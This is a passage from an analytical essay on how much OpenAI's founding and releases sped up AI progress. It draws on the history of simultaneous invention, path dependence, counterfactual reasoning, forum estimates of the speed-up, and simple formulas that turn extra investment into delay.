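A careful newcomer might also slow the others down. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a government project devoted to safety could make private companies more cautious, and that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to doing so. The effect may be modest. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce the share of their computing used for such research only from 50% to 35%.

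OpenAI's founders presented it as a newcomer of this kind, a nonprofit with no shareholders to satisfy. But rivals have to believe the commitment, and within two years the founders were discussing a for-profit company, so DeepMind had no good reason to slow down in response.

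## What the history of invention says about inevitability

Anyone who builds a model of a technology race has to assume how soon a second laboratory would make a discovery if the first did not. Historically, two or more people have often made the same invention at nearly the same time, which suggests somebody would have built large language models without OpenAI. But some inventions came decades after they first became possible, and these are harder to count.

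### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", an article listing 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. They collected the cases mostly from histories of science. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray sent their telephone designs to the patent office on the same day.

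Ogburn explained such coincidences by pointing out that most inventions combine earlier ones. The aeroplane wasn't possible until there was an engine that was both light and powerful. But once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to put an engine in a boat.

Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, went further in 1961. He called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and discoveries that only one person makes "singletons". He thought singletons needed explaining, though most people find multiples surprising. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a singleton is a discovery that someone else would have made if they hadn't heard about it first. According to the historian Brooke, one of Merton's more plausible arguments was that scientists worry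 so much about priority because they know somebody else may make a discovery first.

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied in detail 264 cases in which scientists had independently made the same discovery. The discoverers fought over priority in 92% of the cases from before 1700, but in only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton suggested that scientists might have become more aware that others were likely to make the same discovery.

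The law professor Mark Lemley studied the inevitability of inventions because patents are supposed to reward people for inventions that others would not have made. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) reviewed histories and court cases on fifteen famous technologies, including the steam engine, the telephone and the laser, and found rivals or close predecessors for nearly all of them. Walter Hunt invented a sewing machine ten years before Elias Howe, whom the US Supreme Court later treated as its inventor. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit, the basis of modern computer chips, within a few months of each other. Noyce had no doubt that without his company somebody else would have invented it "in the very near future".

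Most of the exceptions Lemley found were accidents. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould got into one of his bacterial samples, and Charles Goodyear learned to make durable rubber after a batch was left on a stove. The photocopier was the only deliberate invention that Lemley thought nobody else was close to making.

### What the lists leave out

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made. Ogburn admitted that he could have compiled a striking list of those too, but he thought it would mean little, because people have no reason to invent something again once they know about it. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test. A long list of multiples can't be very strong evidence for the theory if inventions made only once don't count against it. Neither list would include inventions that were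 possible but that nobody made.

The lists also mix gaps of very different lengths. Bell and Gray were hours apart. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity to a scientific society in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Ogburn and Thomas also include a result in geometry that one mathematician reached in 1733 and another in 1840. All of these cases support the claim that somebody would have made the discovery eventually. But if large language models would have taken 35 years longer without OpenAI, the same gap as in Mendel's case, then OpenAI made a very large difference.

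People can also disagree about whether two inventions are the same. Lemley describes Thomas Edison's contribution to the light bulb as finding a bamboo filament that worked better than the carbonized paper in an earlier bulb. But Edison also made his filaments thin and highly resistant to current, which made it affordable to light many houses from one power station. Whether his rivals had already invented the light bulb depends on whether this high-resistance design counts as part of the invention. John Howells and Ron Katznelson attacked Lemley's history, and Lemley called their critique "chock full of insults" in *Lemley Responds* (2011).

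The same problem arises with AI. If the invention is a very large neural network trained on text, Google had one before OpenAI published its first GPT. If it is a general model that can pick up new tasks from its prompt, OpenAI had no clear rival until DeepMind finished Gopher.

Measuring how often people independently make the same discovery requires a fair sample of all discoveries, not just the famous ones. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, collects several attempts to do this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said they had been beaten to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a database before publishing it, found that separate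 teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases.

Clancy uses these figures to estimate what happens when a researcher drops an idea. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% to 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

So more than half of dropped ideas would still be missing two decades later. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of finding an idea stays the same, though it may rise as related knowledge grows.

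An average research paper is a poor comparison for GPT-3, and Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. But in 2019 hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that a giant language model would be important. Merton's own account of inevitability has a similar condition. Historians usually know who made a discovery, he pointed out, but not how many others tried and failed, and if few teams work on a problem, the solution may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Before GPT-3, OpenAI was the only laboratory clearly working towards a dense, general language model of that size.

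Merton also noticed that scientists can ignore a published discovery until somebody else makes it again. Baidu's neglected 2017 paper on scaling is an example. Scaling laws were independently discovered more than once, but it doesn't follow that the first discovery would have been enough to start a race.

Wars provide a better test than lists, because they cut groups of able scientists off from each other. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. According to a study that Clancy describes, the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85% from its pre-war level, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had puzzled him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked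 extensively on problems like it. So a country with excellent mathematicians can miss useful results for decades. This is less likely with AI, because companies look for things that customers will pay for, whereas mathematicians have more freedom to pursue different questions.

### How small events can decide which technology wins

Economists use the term path dependence for cases in which early, sometimes accidental events determine what happens much later. Paul David's 1985 example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typewriter makers adopted it in the 1870s, typists learned it, and employers then bought the machines that typists already knew how to use. David thought this had kept out better layouts. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence for a better layout. Even if they were right, a different layout could have become standard by coming first.

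W. Brian Arthur showed how this works in a model he published in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. A customer who prefers B will still choose A if

r × (users of A − users of B) > p

where r is the benefit from each additional user and p is the strength of the customer's preference for B. If r is 1 and p is 10, then once A is more than 10 users ahead, everybody chooses A, and B never gains another customer. One of the technologies always wins in the end, but chance decides which one, and it may be the one that would have turned out worse.

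The US Navy chose nuclear reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines in the early 1950s, and most nuclear power stations now use similar ones. In 1990 Robin Cowan argued that these reactors became standard because of their early lead, and that other designs might have been better with the same investment.

Path dependence is mainly an argument about what AI would have been like without OpenAI. If DeepMind's game-playing agents had attracted the money that went to language models, companies might have written software and designed chips for those agents instead. But path dependence can also affect how fast AI advances, because the industry may settle on an approach that takes longer to reach the same abilities.

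### Technologies that had to wait

The photocopier is a better example of how an invention can be delayed. Chester Carlson made his first copy in 1938 by using static electricity to attract powder to an image. Lemley notes that physicists had been making images with static electricity since the 1780s, so the basic science was old. Large companies were working on photographic methods instead, and more than twenty of them turned Carlson down. The first really successful machine went on sale in 1959.

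Scaling before GPT-3 looks somewhat like the case of Carlson's machine, because a large company could have afforded it but most experts were pursuing other ideas. The important difference is that Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were already making their language models larger for their own purposes, while nobody was gradually getting closer to Carlson's machine through other work.

Solar and nuclear power are the usual examples of stalled technologies in the debate over AI. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which cloud companies sell language models as dull infrastructure. Its author defended the scenario against critics by arguing that technologies can stall without excitement and market pressure. He wrote that people had abandoned solar power for a couple of decades in the 1970s and 1980s, and nuclear power as well.

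Neither example fits those dates. Governments spent much more on solar research after the 1973 oil crisis. The United States cut its spending in the 1980s, but work continued there and in Japan, and solar panels became much cheaper over the two decades. World production of nuclear electricity grew more than twentyfold between 1970 and 1990. Nuclear power did stall afterwards in many countries because of high costs, slow construction and public opposition, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

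Even with the dates corrected, the comparison with AI is loose. Solar panels became cheaper largely because factories made more of them, so weak demand slowed their progress. Language models could use chips that people were already buying for games, cloud computing and other kinds of AI. A nuclear plant costs billions of dollars and can take ten years to build, whereas GPT-3 cost millions, and Google could have trained one in a few months without asking anyone's permission. These differences make it hard to believe that language models would have stalled for several decades, but a delay of a few years is much more plausible, since it would have required only that a handful of research managers stayed interested in other work.

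### How to judge an imagined history

The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed tests for counterfactuals in a book they edited in 1996. A writer should state exactly what changes and which outcome is in question, and should alter as few known facts as possible. Someone who wonders whether the First World War would have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand can suppose that his driver didn't take a wrong turn, but shouldn't also suppose that Austria-Hungary was a democracy. The writer then has to follow the consequences consistently, dropping anything that depended on what was removed. Each step should also fit what people know about how the world works.

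The smallest suitable change to history that removes OpenAI is for Altman to give up the idea in 2015, as he says he nearly did. Google still owns DeepMind and invents the transformer, and Musk still has his money and his fear of Google. But Irving, Microsoft and Anthropic's founders lose what they gained from OpenAI, so we can't assume that Anthropic still exists.

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world without OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. It also removes the early warnings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and in it the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton never becomes worried. Because it changes so much at once, the story can't show what OpenAI's absence alone would have done. It explores whether a world without people who worried about AI would have had more time to make it safe. It argues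 that it would not, because somebody would eventually have noticed that scaling works, and companies would then have advanced faster and with less care.

In the story, cloud companies sell crude language models in 2021 and reach the scale of GPT-3.5 in 2025, about three years late. Then they speed up, and by 2028 they have mostly caught up with a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. This could happen, since anyone who starts late can use better chips.

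But the scenario also includes a change unrelated to AI safety that makes it easier for the AI companies to catch up late. During the pandemic, European regulators pressure ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, into licensing its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others. Chips are therefore much easier to produce when the AI companies suddenly want them. Without this change, the companies might have caught up more slowly.

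The story also has training sets growing from trillions of tokens to quintillions within months. This is physically implausible, because a quintillion is about 70,000 times the fourteen trillion words that Hassabis believes the internet contains. Its author acknowledges that the story isn't evidence, and it works better as a reminder that progress can still be fast after a late start.

The essay's critics thought less would have changed without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. One of them thought the world would look much like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in introductory philosophy courses, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match people. Yudkowsky had introduced some founders to investors, but the critic thought other people would have found each other and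 done something similar.

This follows the rule about small changes, but it assumes that replacements would have appeared, which is the point in dispute. The essayist complained that his critics treated technology as predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals, would have concentrated on large language models. Microsoft's record gives him some support, since its Turing-NLG came after GPT-2 and was meant for search and Office.

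Another critic suggested that a company like Replika, which sells chatbots as companions, might have found that its users also wanted help with essays and homework. It would then have had a commercial reason to make its model larger, even if nobody there cared about AGI. This is a better counterfactual because the critic specifies who would have acted and why, though such a company would still have needed someone to pay for a giant model.

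### "Someone else would have done it"

The people who built advanced AI have also used inevitability to justify themselves, arguing that if another laboratory will build a dangerous system anyway, a careful person may as well build it first. In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects to the same defence of RLHF because the likely "someone else" was often another safety-minded researcher with the same excuse. This objection also applies to building advanced AI.

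Suppose, with invented numbers, that three laboratories can build something and each has a 70% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

If one of the three laboratories holds back, the chance that another builds the technology is still 1 − 0.3², or 91%, so each can truthfully say its own restraint would make little difference. But if all three hold back for the same reason, nobody builds it. Ngo recommends that people choose as though they were deciding for a much larger group, partly because others copy them and partly because people who think alike tend to reach the same decision.

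He is equally suspicious of a related argument, that making progress now is safer because it uses up an overhang that would otherwise cause a sudden jump later. Safety researchers have used this argument to defend, among other things, faster work on training methods and more investment. Each time they assumed that something else would limit progress later, but nothing will if they speed up everything. Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that better algorithms would reduce the overhang of unused computation. Ngo was shocked to hear later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would create more computation.

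The best reply to Ngo is that he is mostly discussing what a group should have done, not what would have happened without one laboratory. If OpenAI alone had been missing, everyone else would still have reasoned as before. A researcher at Google who believes that somebody will build a giant model anyway is more likely to build one, which makes OpenAI easier to replace. Many of the possible replacements were also not thinking about safety at all. Shazeer wanted a trillion-parameter model in 2017, Meena's developers wanted a better chatbot, and Naver wanted a model that was good at Korean.

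Still, some of the people who could have replaced OpenAI learned their work there. Anthropic's founders and Irving count as replacements only if they would have done similar work without that experience.

### What can change when an invention is inevitable

The most reasonable reading of this history is that an invention can be nearly certain to arrive while its date, owner and uses remain open. Gray had his own working approach to the telephone, so people would have had telephones without Bell, but a small change in events might have put a different company in control of them.

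The aeroplane shows that the owner of a patent can affect how fast a technology develops. Other people were close to building an aeroplane when the Wright brothers flew, and Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better ones. But the Wrights had a broad patent, and Lemley says their lawsuits held back those better aircraft for more than a decade. The dispute ended only when the US government made the companies share their patents so that they could build planes for the First World War.

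The transformer, cheaper chips and the many companies interested in language make it very likely that somebody would have built powerful language models without OpenAI. But Google would probably have had them first, and it had little wish to let the public talk to its models. If Google had kept them inside its search engine and translation service, other companies would have had less reason to spend billions on chips, and the next generation of models could also have come later.

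## Estimates of how much time OpenAI took off the timeline

Estimates of how much OpenAI, or something it did, sped up AI progress range from one week to ten years. Nearly all are informal guesses from online forums about AI safety, and some of the people who made them admitted they hadn't thought about the number for long. The guesses are still useful, because anyone who gives a number has to decide what would have happened otherwise. Christiano and Habryka argued about theirs in the most detail, in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), an essay defending his work on human feedback.

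| Who and when | Event removed | What comes later | Delay | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's critic, 2020 | OpenAI's bet on scaling | Much larger language models | "At best a handful of years" | Argument from market incentives |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 and its scaling laws | Either of the two | 6 months (90% range 1 to 18) | Case studies and judgement |
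| Christiano, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks | Guess based on investment |
| Habryka, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks | $10 billion of investment, weighted three to five times |
| Forum commenter, 2023 | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | ChatGPT-like ability | 3 to 7 years | "Eyeballing" |
| Forum commenter, 2023 | The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | A release by Google or another company | About 6 months | Guess |
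| Forum commenter, 2023 | Anthropic | AGI | 3 to 5 months | Guess that Anthropic hurried OpenAI's releases |
| Forum commenter, 2023 | The safety community's part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | AGI | Under 4 years | Generations of chips |
| Another in the same discussion | The same | AGI | About 5 years | None given |
| Forum commenter, 2025 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | The AI of 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Judgement about history |
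| *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, 2025 | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the early warnings | Models of GPT-3.5's scale | About 3 years, mostly made up by 2028 | Fiction |
| Forum commenter, 2025 | Further work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | AGI | 5 to 10 years | Guess about how much others depend on them |

Most of these estimates assume that OpenAI existed but did not do something it did in reality. The rest assume that OpenAI never existed, but also that DeepMind and Anthropic were missing or different, so none of the estimates isolates the effect of OpenAI's founding, which is the question here.

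### Which estimates disagree

The guesses of one to four weeks and three to seven years don't conflict, because they are for different scenarios. Christiano's shorter figure is for a world in which OpenAI keeps everything it had built by November 2022 and only holds back ChatGPT. OpenAI had already finished GPT-4, which it released three and a half months after ChatGPT, so the public would soon have had something at least as impressive to try. The commenter who guessed three to seven years imagined a world without OpenAI's decisions to build GPT-3 and invest in RLHF, and argued that few organizations could have tried either and even fewer would have.

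Branwen's critic and this commenter nearly agree about the length of the delay but disagree about its importance. The critic thought it would be better for OpenAI to have advanced AI in 2024 than for someone else to have it in 2026, but he didn't expect the gap to make much difference to safety research. Branwen compared the gap with the time left until AGI. Shane Legg of DeepMind had long predicted AGI for around 2028, then eight years away, so even two years would have been a quarter of that time.

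Rethink Priorities' estimate of six months is harder to reconcile with the commenter's three to seven years. The estimates differ partly because they are for different milestones. Rethink Priorities would have counted the discovery of scaling laws as enough, whereas a chatbot like ChatGPT also needs a giant model and a way to make it follow instructions. But the top of Rethink Priorities' range is 18 months, half of the commenter's lowest figure, so they probably also disagree about how soon another company would have paid for a large model.

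The people who discussed the safety community's influence in 2023 disagreed more clearly, because they were answering the same question. One thought AGI would have come less than four years later without that influence. Another was "very angry" about a speed-up of around five years. A third was surprised that the figure was so low, having thought people believed it was 10 to 40 years. A fourth put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at about 3%. The main argument for a ten-year limit was that chips would be so cheap by then that somebody would try what the laboratories were already doing.

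The estimate of five to ten years is for a different event, in which the three leading laboratories stopped work in 2025. The commenter believed that everyone else was either following them or pursuing dead ends. By late 2026 Moonshot AI was only months behind the leaders and Microsoft was training strong models of its own, so a similar stop now would probably cause a much shorter delay.

### Two simple worlds

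The commenter who guessed three to seven years used two models, which they admitted were false, to explain why people disagree so much. In the first, only the price of computation matters, and AGI arrives when enough computation becomes affordable. In the second, the price doesn't matter, and AGI requires a series of steps that researchers take roughly in order, such as inventing the transformer, developing RLHF, and scaling up from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

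Suppose, with invented dates, that OpenAI makes a model like GPT-3 possible in 2020 and that nobody else would have built one until 2024.

| | Model like GPT-3 | AGI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation sets the date, with OpenAI | 2020 | 2040 | 20 |
| Computation sets the date, without OpenAI | 2024 | 2040 | 16 |
| Ideas set the date, with OpenAI | 2020 | 2036 | 16 |
| Ideas set the date, without OpenAI | 2024 | 2040 | 16 |

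If computation determines when AGI arrives, OpenAI does not bring it any closer, but gives researchers four more years to study language models and everyone else an earlier warning. If ideas determine when it arrives, OpenAI brings AGI forward by four years, so people get the warning earlier but have no more time to act on it. The commenter thought that praising OpenAI for the warning would then mean thanking it for news of a problem it had caused.

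The best-known forecast based mainly on computation is a report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected her method and expected AI earlier, once offering even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. If Cotra's approach is right, one lab's early success with language models should make little difference to when AGI arrives, unless it also makes computation cheaper or software better.

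A company can partly make up for a worse training method by using more chips, or use fewer chips by finding a better method. Forecasters therefore measure effective computation, which is the computation used, adjusted for improvements in software. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts GPT-4's training at about 10²⁴ operations and Cotra's median estimate for human-level AI at 10³⁵, a hundred billion times as many, though better software reduces the number of actual operations needed.

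*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* attributes about half of the progress over five recent years to software, including better training methods, data and prompts. This estimate is also a guess, but if it's roughly right, neither simple world is close to the real one.

Chip prices depend partly on OpenAI, because the race that followed ChatGPT gave Nvidia and its suppliers more money to design chips and build capacity. In a 2025 forum debate, someone who considered early language models good for safety conceded that AI chips were further along as a result. So OpenAI could have brought AGI forward even if computation were all that mattered.

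The weakness of the ideas world is that the steps may not need to come in a fixed order. The commenter who guessed a delay of less than four years argued that many different network designs could probably do what the transformer does. On this view, researchers mostly made progress by trying things that new hardware had just made possible. Demand from video games would have kept graphics processors improving without any AI companies, so even if serious work on AGI had started ten years later, researchers might have needed only one or two extra generations of chips to reach it.

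The commenter who guessed five to ten years thought that other companies mostly waited for a leading laboratory to show that an idea worked. Many people had been thinking about training models to reason, but the commenter believed that companies spent heavily on it only after OpenAI's impressive demonstration with o1. DeepSeek was already working on reasoning training, which suggests a shorter delay in that case. GPT-3 supports the commenter's view better, since no other company is known to have been about to build a similar model. Another participant added that breakthroughs had often come from a small team working in an unpopular direction, and doubted that somebody else would have come up with GPT a month later if Radford had not pursued it.

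### From dollars to weeks

The $10 billion in Habryka's estimate is his guess at how much ChatGPT added to AI investment. He thought total investment in 2023, defined broadly, was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and could easily have been about 50% higher or lower. He attributed half of this variation to how well particular products did, which gives $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product of recent years, so he thought it reasonable to attribute $10 billion to it, which is 20% of the lower figure and 8% of the higher one.

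Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure was far too high. He accepted it once he understood how much Habryka was counting as AI investment, because $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of that total. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the release's whole effect was one to four weeks.

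He gave no formula, but a simple one comes close to his figure for investment. Suppose that

effective computation = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of software

and that AGI arrives when effective computation reaches a certain level. Suppose also that spending doubles every two years, computation per dollar doubles every two years, and software becomes twice as efficient every year. Software then supplies half of the progress, and effective computation doubles twice a year. If ChatGPT permanently raised investment by a fraction x, AGI would have come later without it by

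52 × log₂(1 + x) / 2 = 26 × log₂(1 + x) weeks

| Lasting increase in investment | Where the figure comes from | Delay without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion out of $500 billion | 0.7 weeks |
| 5% | $10 billion out of $200 billion | 1.8 weeks |
| 20% | $10 billion out of $50 billion | 7 weeks |
| 25% | 5%, weighted five times | 8 weeks |
| 40% | Alphabet's spending in 2024, compared with its earlier trend | 13 weeks |
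| 100% | ChatGPT doubled investment | 26 weeks |
| 300% | ChatGPT quadrupled investment | 52 weeks |

The first two rows roughly match Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks. The third comes from another participant, who thought Habryka's total was much too high and that the major companies would invest only about $50 billion in AI in 2023. The same $10 billion is a larger share of that smaller total.

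Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and so should count three to five times as much. The formula then gives a delay of 2 to 8 weeks. His own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the amount of money would imply.

Both men were writing in early 2023, before most of the boom. Ngo notes in *What just happened?* that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that the capital expenditure of five technology companies now exceeds world investment in oil and natural gas production. Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without ChatGPT, but 2% to 5% now looks too low. The 40% in the table fits what happened better, though Alphabet's capital expenditure includes much besides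 AI, and ChatGPT was not the only reason it rose.

Under the formula, every doubling of investment brings AGI forward by six months. If ChatGPT eventually made investment four times what it would otherwise have been, it brought AGI forward by a year. A three-year speed-up would require 64 times as much investment, and a seven-year speed-up more than 16,000 times as much. Extra money alone therefore can't plausibly explain a speed-up of three to seven years. For a speed-up that large, the world without OpenAI would also have had to lack important ideas or use its computers for something less useful. The formula assumes that every laboratory is already working on an approach that leads to AGI. If DeepMind had kept using its chips for simulated worlds, and that approach did not lead to AGI, those chips would have contributed nothing to progress.

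The formula also ignores replacements. Christiano called these a huge correction and suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. Suppose that spending stays flat until the first popular chatbot appears and then doubles every year, so that effective computation doubles two and a half times a year from then on. If a rival would have released its own chatbot six months later, spending at any later date is lower by half a doubling, and AGI comes

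0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 years

later, or about ten weeks. If nobody else would have released one for three years, spending is lower by three doublings and AGI comes 1.2 years later. If software for language models also fails to improve during those three years, because hardly anyone is working on them, it loses another three doublings and the delay is 2.4 years. Only the cheaper chips keep it below three.

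These last figures are more relevant to OpenAI's founding than Christiano's. They suggest that if the chatbot had arrived several years late, AGI could have arrived one or two years late, assuming spending and software resumed from where they would have been three years earlier. They probably understate the importance of money, since investors also pay for the researchers who improve the software.

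People readily infer how much sooner AGI will arrive from how much sooner a product was released. In 2023, for example, one commenter guessed that Anthropic had taken three to five months off the time until AGI, mainly because competition from it had hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4. The commenter thought that releasing a product earlier would bring AGI forward by at least as much, because earlier products attract investment and talent that speed up everything else.

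The person who replied called this a big leap. If ChatGPT had come out a few months later and GPT-4 had appeared on schedule, the leading laboratories would have carried on with their research, since they already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. The effect of the later release then depends on what attracts investors. If they need a certain amount of time to respond to an exciting product, releasing ChatGPT earlier brings investment forward. If they respond to how capable the best public model is, ChatGPT's release date hardly matters once GPT-4 is out. The replier thought the truth was somewhere between the two. OpenAI released GPT-4 so soon after ChatGPT that even the first assumption would give a delay of little more than three and a half months, unless early investment compounds in the way the commenter described.

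### Would a late start have been made up?

The idea of an overhang suggests that even these estimates of the delay are too long. Without OpenAI, companies might have ignored language models for several years while chips became cheaper and their own budgets grew. Once they noticed what the models could do, they could have spent a great deal at once. A $1 billion training run is fewer than eight doublings from a $5 million one, and Google could have afforded both in the same year.

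Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. He thought that if researchers had avoided the technique, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt. For the same reason, he preferred that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A company that already spends $10 billion on a model will have trouble spending ten times as much the next year, whereas one that spends $1 billion may manage it.

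This argument combines two claims. The first is that AI development would have partly caught up after a later start, so OpenAI shortened the timeline by less than it seems. The second is that catching up rapidly would have been more dangerous than steady progress. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for instance because they think a few extra years at the beginning are worth faster progress later.

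In another discussion, before GPT-4 came out, Christiano partly agreed with the early members of OpenAI who had made this argument. He thought the overhang had been real, and that avoiding it was worth more than all the direct safety research people would have done with the extra time if AI had been slower five years earlier. But he thought speeding up AI had done greater harm, including by leaving the safety community less time to grow. He concluded that the argument had been wrong overall and that people had probably believed it partly because it suited them.

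Ngo's reply in *What just happened?* starts from what he calls the most basic model of progress, in which things take time and doing them earlier lets people do more later. An overhang can outweigh this only if something else, such as chip supply, holds progress back later, and safety researchers were helping to speed up those other things too. He thought hardware was the best remaining candidate for such a bottleneck, but the amount of money now going into data centres and chips has weakened that case too.

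Ngo also points out that many of the same people now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers a similar scenario, in which software progress might become ten times as fast once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. If that can happen, a shortage of chips would not prevent rapid AI progress, and work that people justified as reducing the hardware overhang brought the singularity closer. Ngo doesn't expect such a singularity himself, but he argues that people who believe in it can't consistently defend the work on those grounds.

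Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes two further objections. One is that progress is exponential, so a slight push now could bring catastrophe significantly closer. Exponential growth alone does not imply this. If AI's abilities double every year, a laboratory that gets a month ahead of schedule will still be only a month ahead ten years later, even though its lead in ability will have grown. The time saved would grow only if each advance also raised the growth rate, as it would if AI were speeding up AI research.

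Conjecture also objects, more convincingly, that using up an overhang can't be clearly separated from discovering new abilities. For example, people who asked GPT-3 to explain its arithmetic were only making better use of an existing model, but the same idea, chain-of-thought prompting, later led to reasoning training and much stronger models.

Ngo and Conjecture give good reasons not to speed up AI on purpose, but less reason to think that the field couldn't have caught up after a late start. Google would still have had its money and chips, and after several quiet years it could have built larger models much faster than OpenAI did. But it couldn't have bought everything it needed at once. Without several years of demand from AI companies, Nvidia would have been making fewer suitable chips, and engineers would have had less experience running tens of thousands of them at a time. Catching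 up would probably have removed a good part of the delay in spending, but less of the delay in software.

### When could useful safety research begin?

For people worried about the dangers of AI, the value of an extra year depends on what they can do with it. In the same 2023 discussion as the guess of three to seven years, another participant argued that safety researchers had lost almost nothing because of OpenAI, since most of their work before language models was a dead end.

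Much of the older writing imagined an AI that worked like a computer program and carried out its goal literally. One thought experiment involved an "Outcome Pump", a machine that grants wishes without understanding what the person wants. Language models turned out to be fairly good at working out what people mean, and they gave researchers something to experiment on. If serious work could begin only once these models existed, a delay of a few years would have kept researchers studying the wrong problem for longer.

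The commenter who had made the estimate found this challenge fair and restated the estimate. The important period is the preparation time between when people can first make real technical progress on safety and when AGI arrives. OpenAI may have brought both the start and the end of that period forward, so its effect depends on which moved further. The commenter guessed that language models always come a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are impressive and useful enough to drive its development. In that case OpenAI would have left the preparation time about the same, as in the rows of the earlier table where the date depends on ideas.

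But some useful safety research came before large language models. OpenAI and DeepMind's joint paper on human preferences came out a year before GPT-1, and its method became the usual way to train chatbots. Around 2018, researchers had three main proposals for supervising AIs that are better than people at a task. Ngo says work on human feedback was meant to be the first step towards them, but he thinks the next step mostly never came. He is now hopeful about theoretical work on the nature of agents and their goals, much of which can be done without a language model.

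Extra years could also have been useful even without producing lasting research. Christiano argued that the safety community was growing for reasons unrelated to progress in AI, so with more time, more trained people would have been ready to start when language models arrived.

The invented dates in the earlier table show how much these beliefs matter. Suppose that a year of safety research before language models is worth a fraction w of a year after them. If computation sets the date of AGI, OpenAI turns four early years into four later ones, and safety researchers gain

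4 × (1 − w) years

of useful time. If ideas set the date, OpenAI removes four early years and they lose 4 × w. When w is a quarter, OpenAI gives them three useful years in the first case and costs them one in the second. When early research is worth just as much as later research, they gain nothing in the first case and lose all four years in the second.
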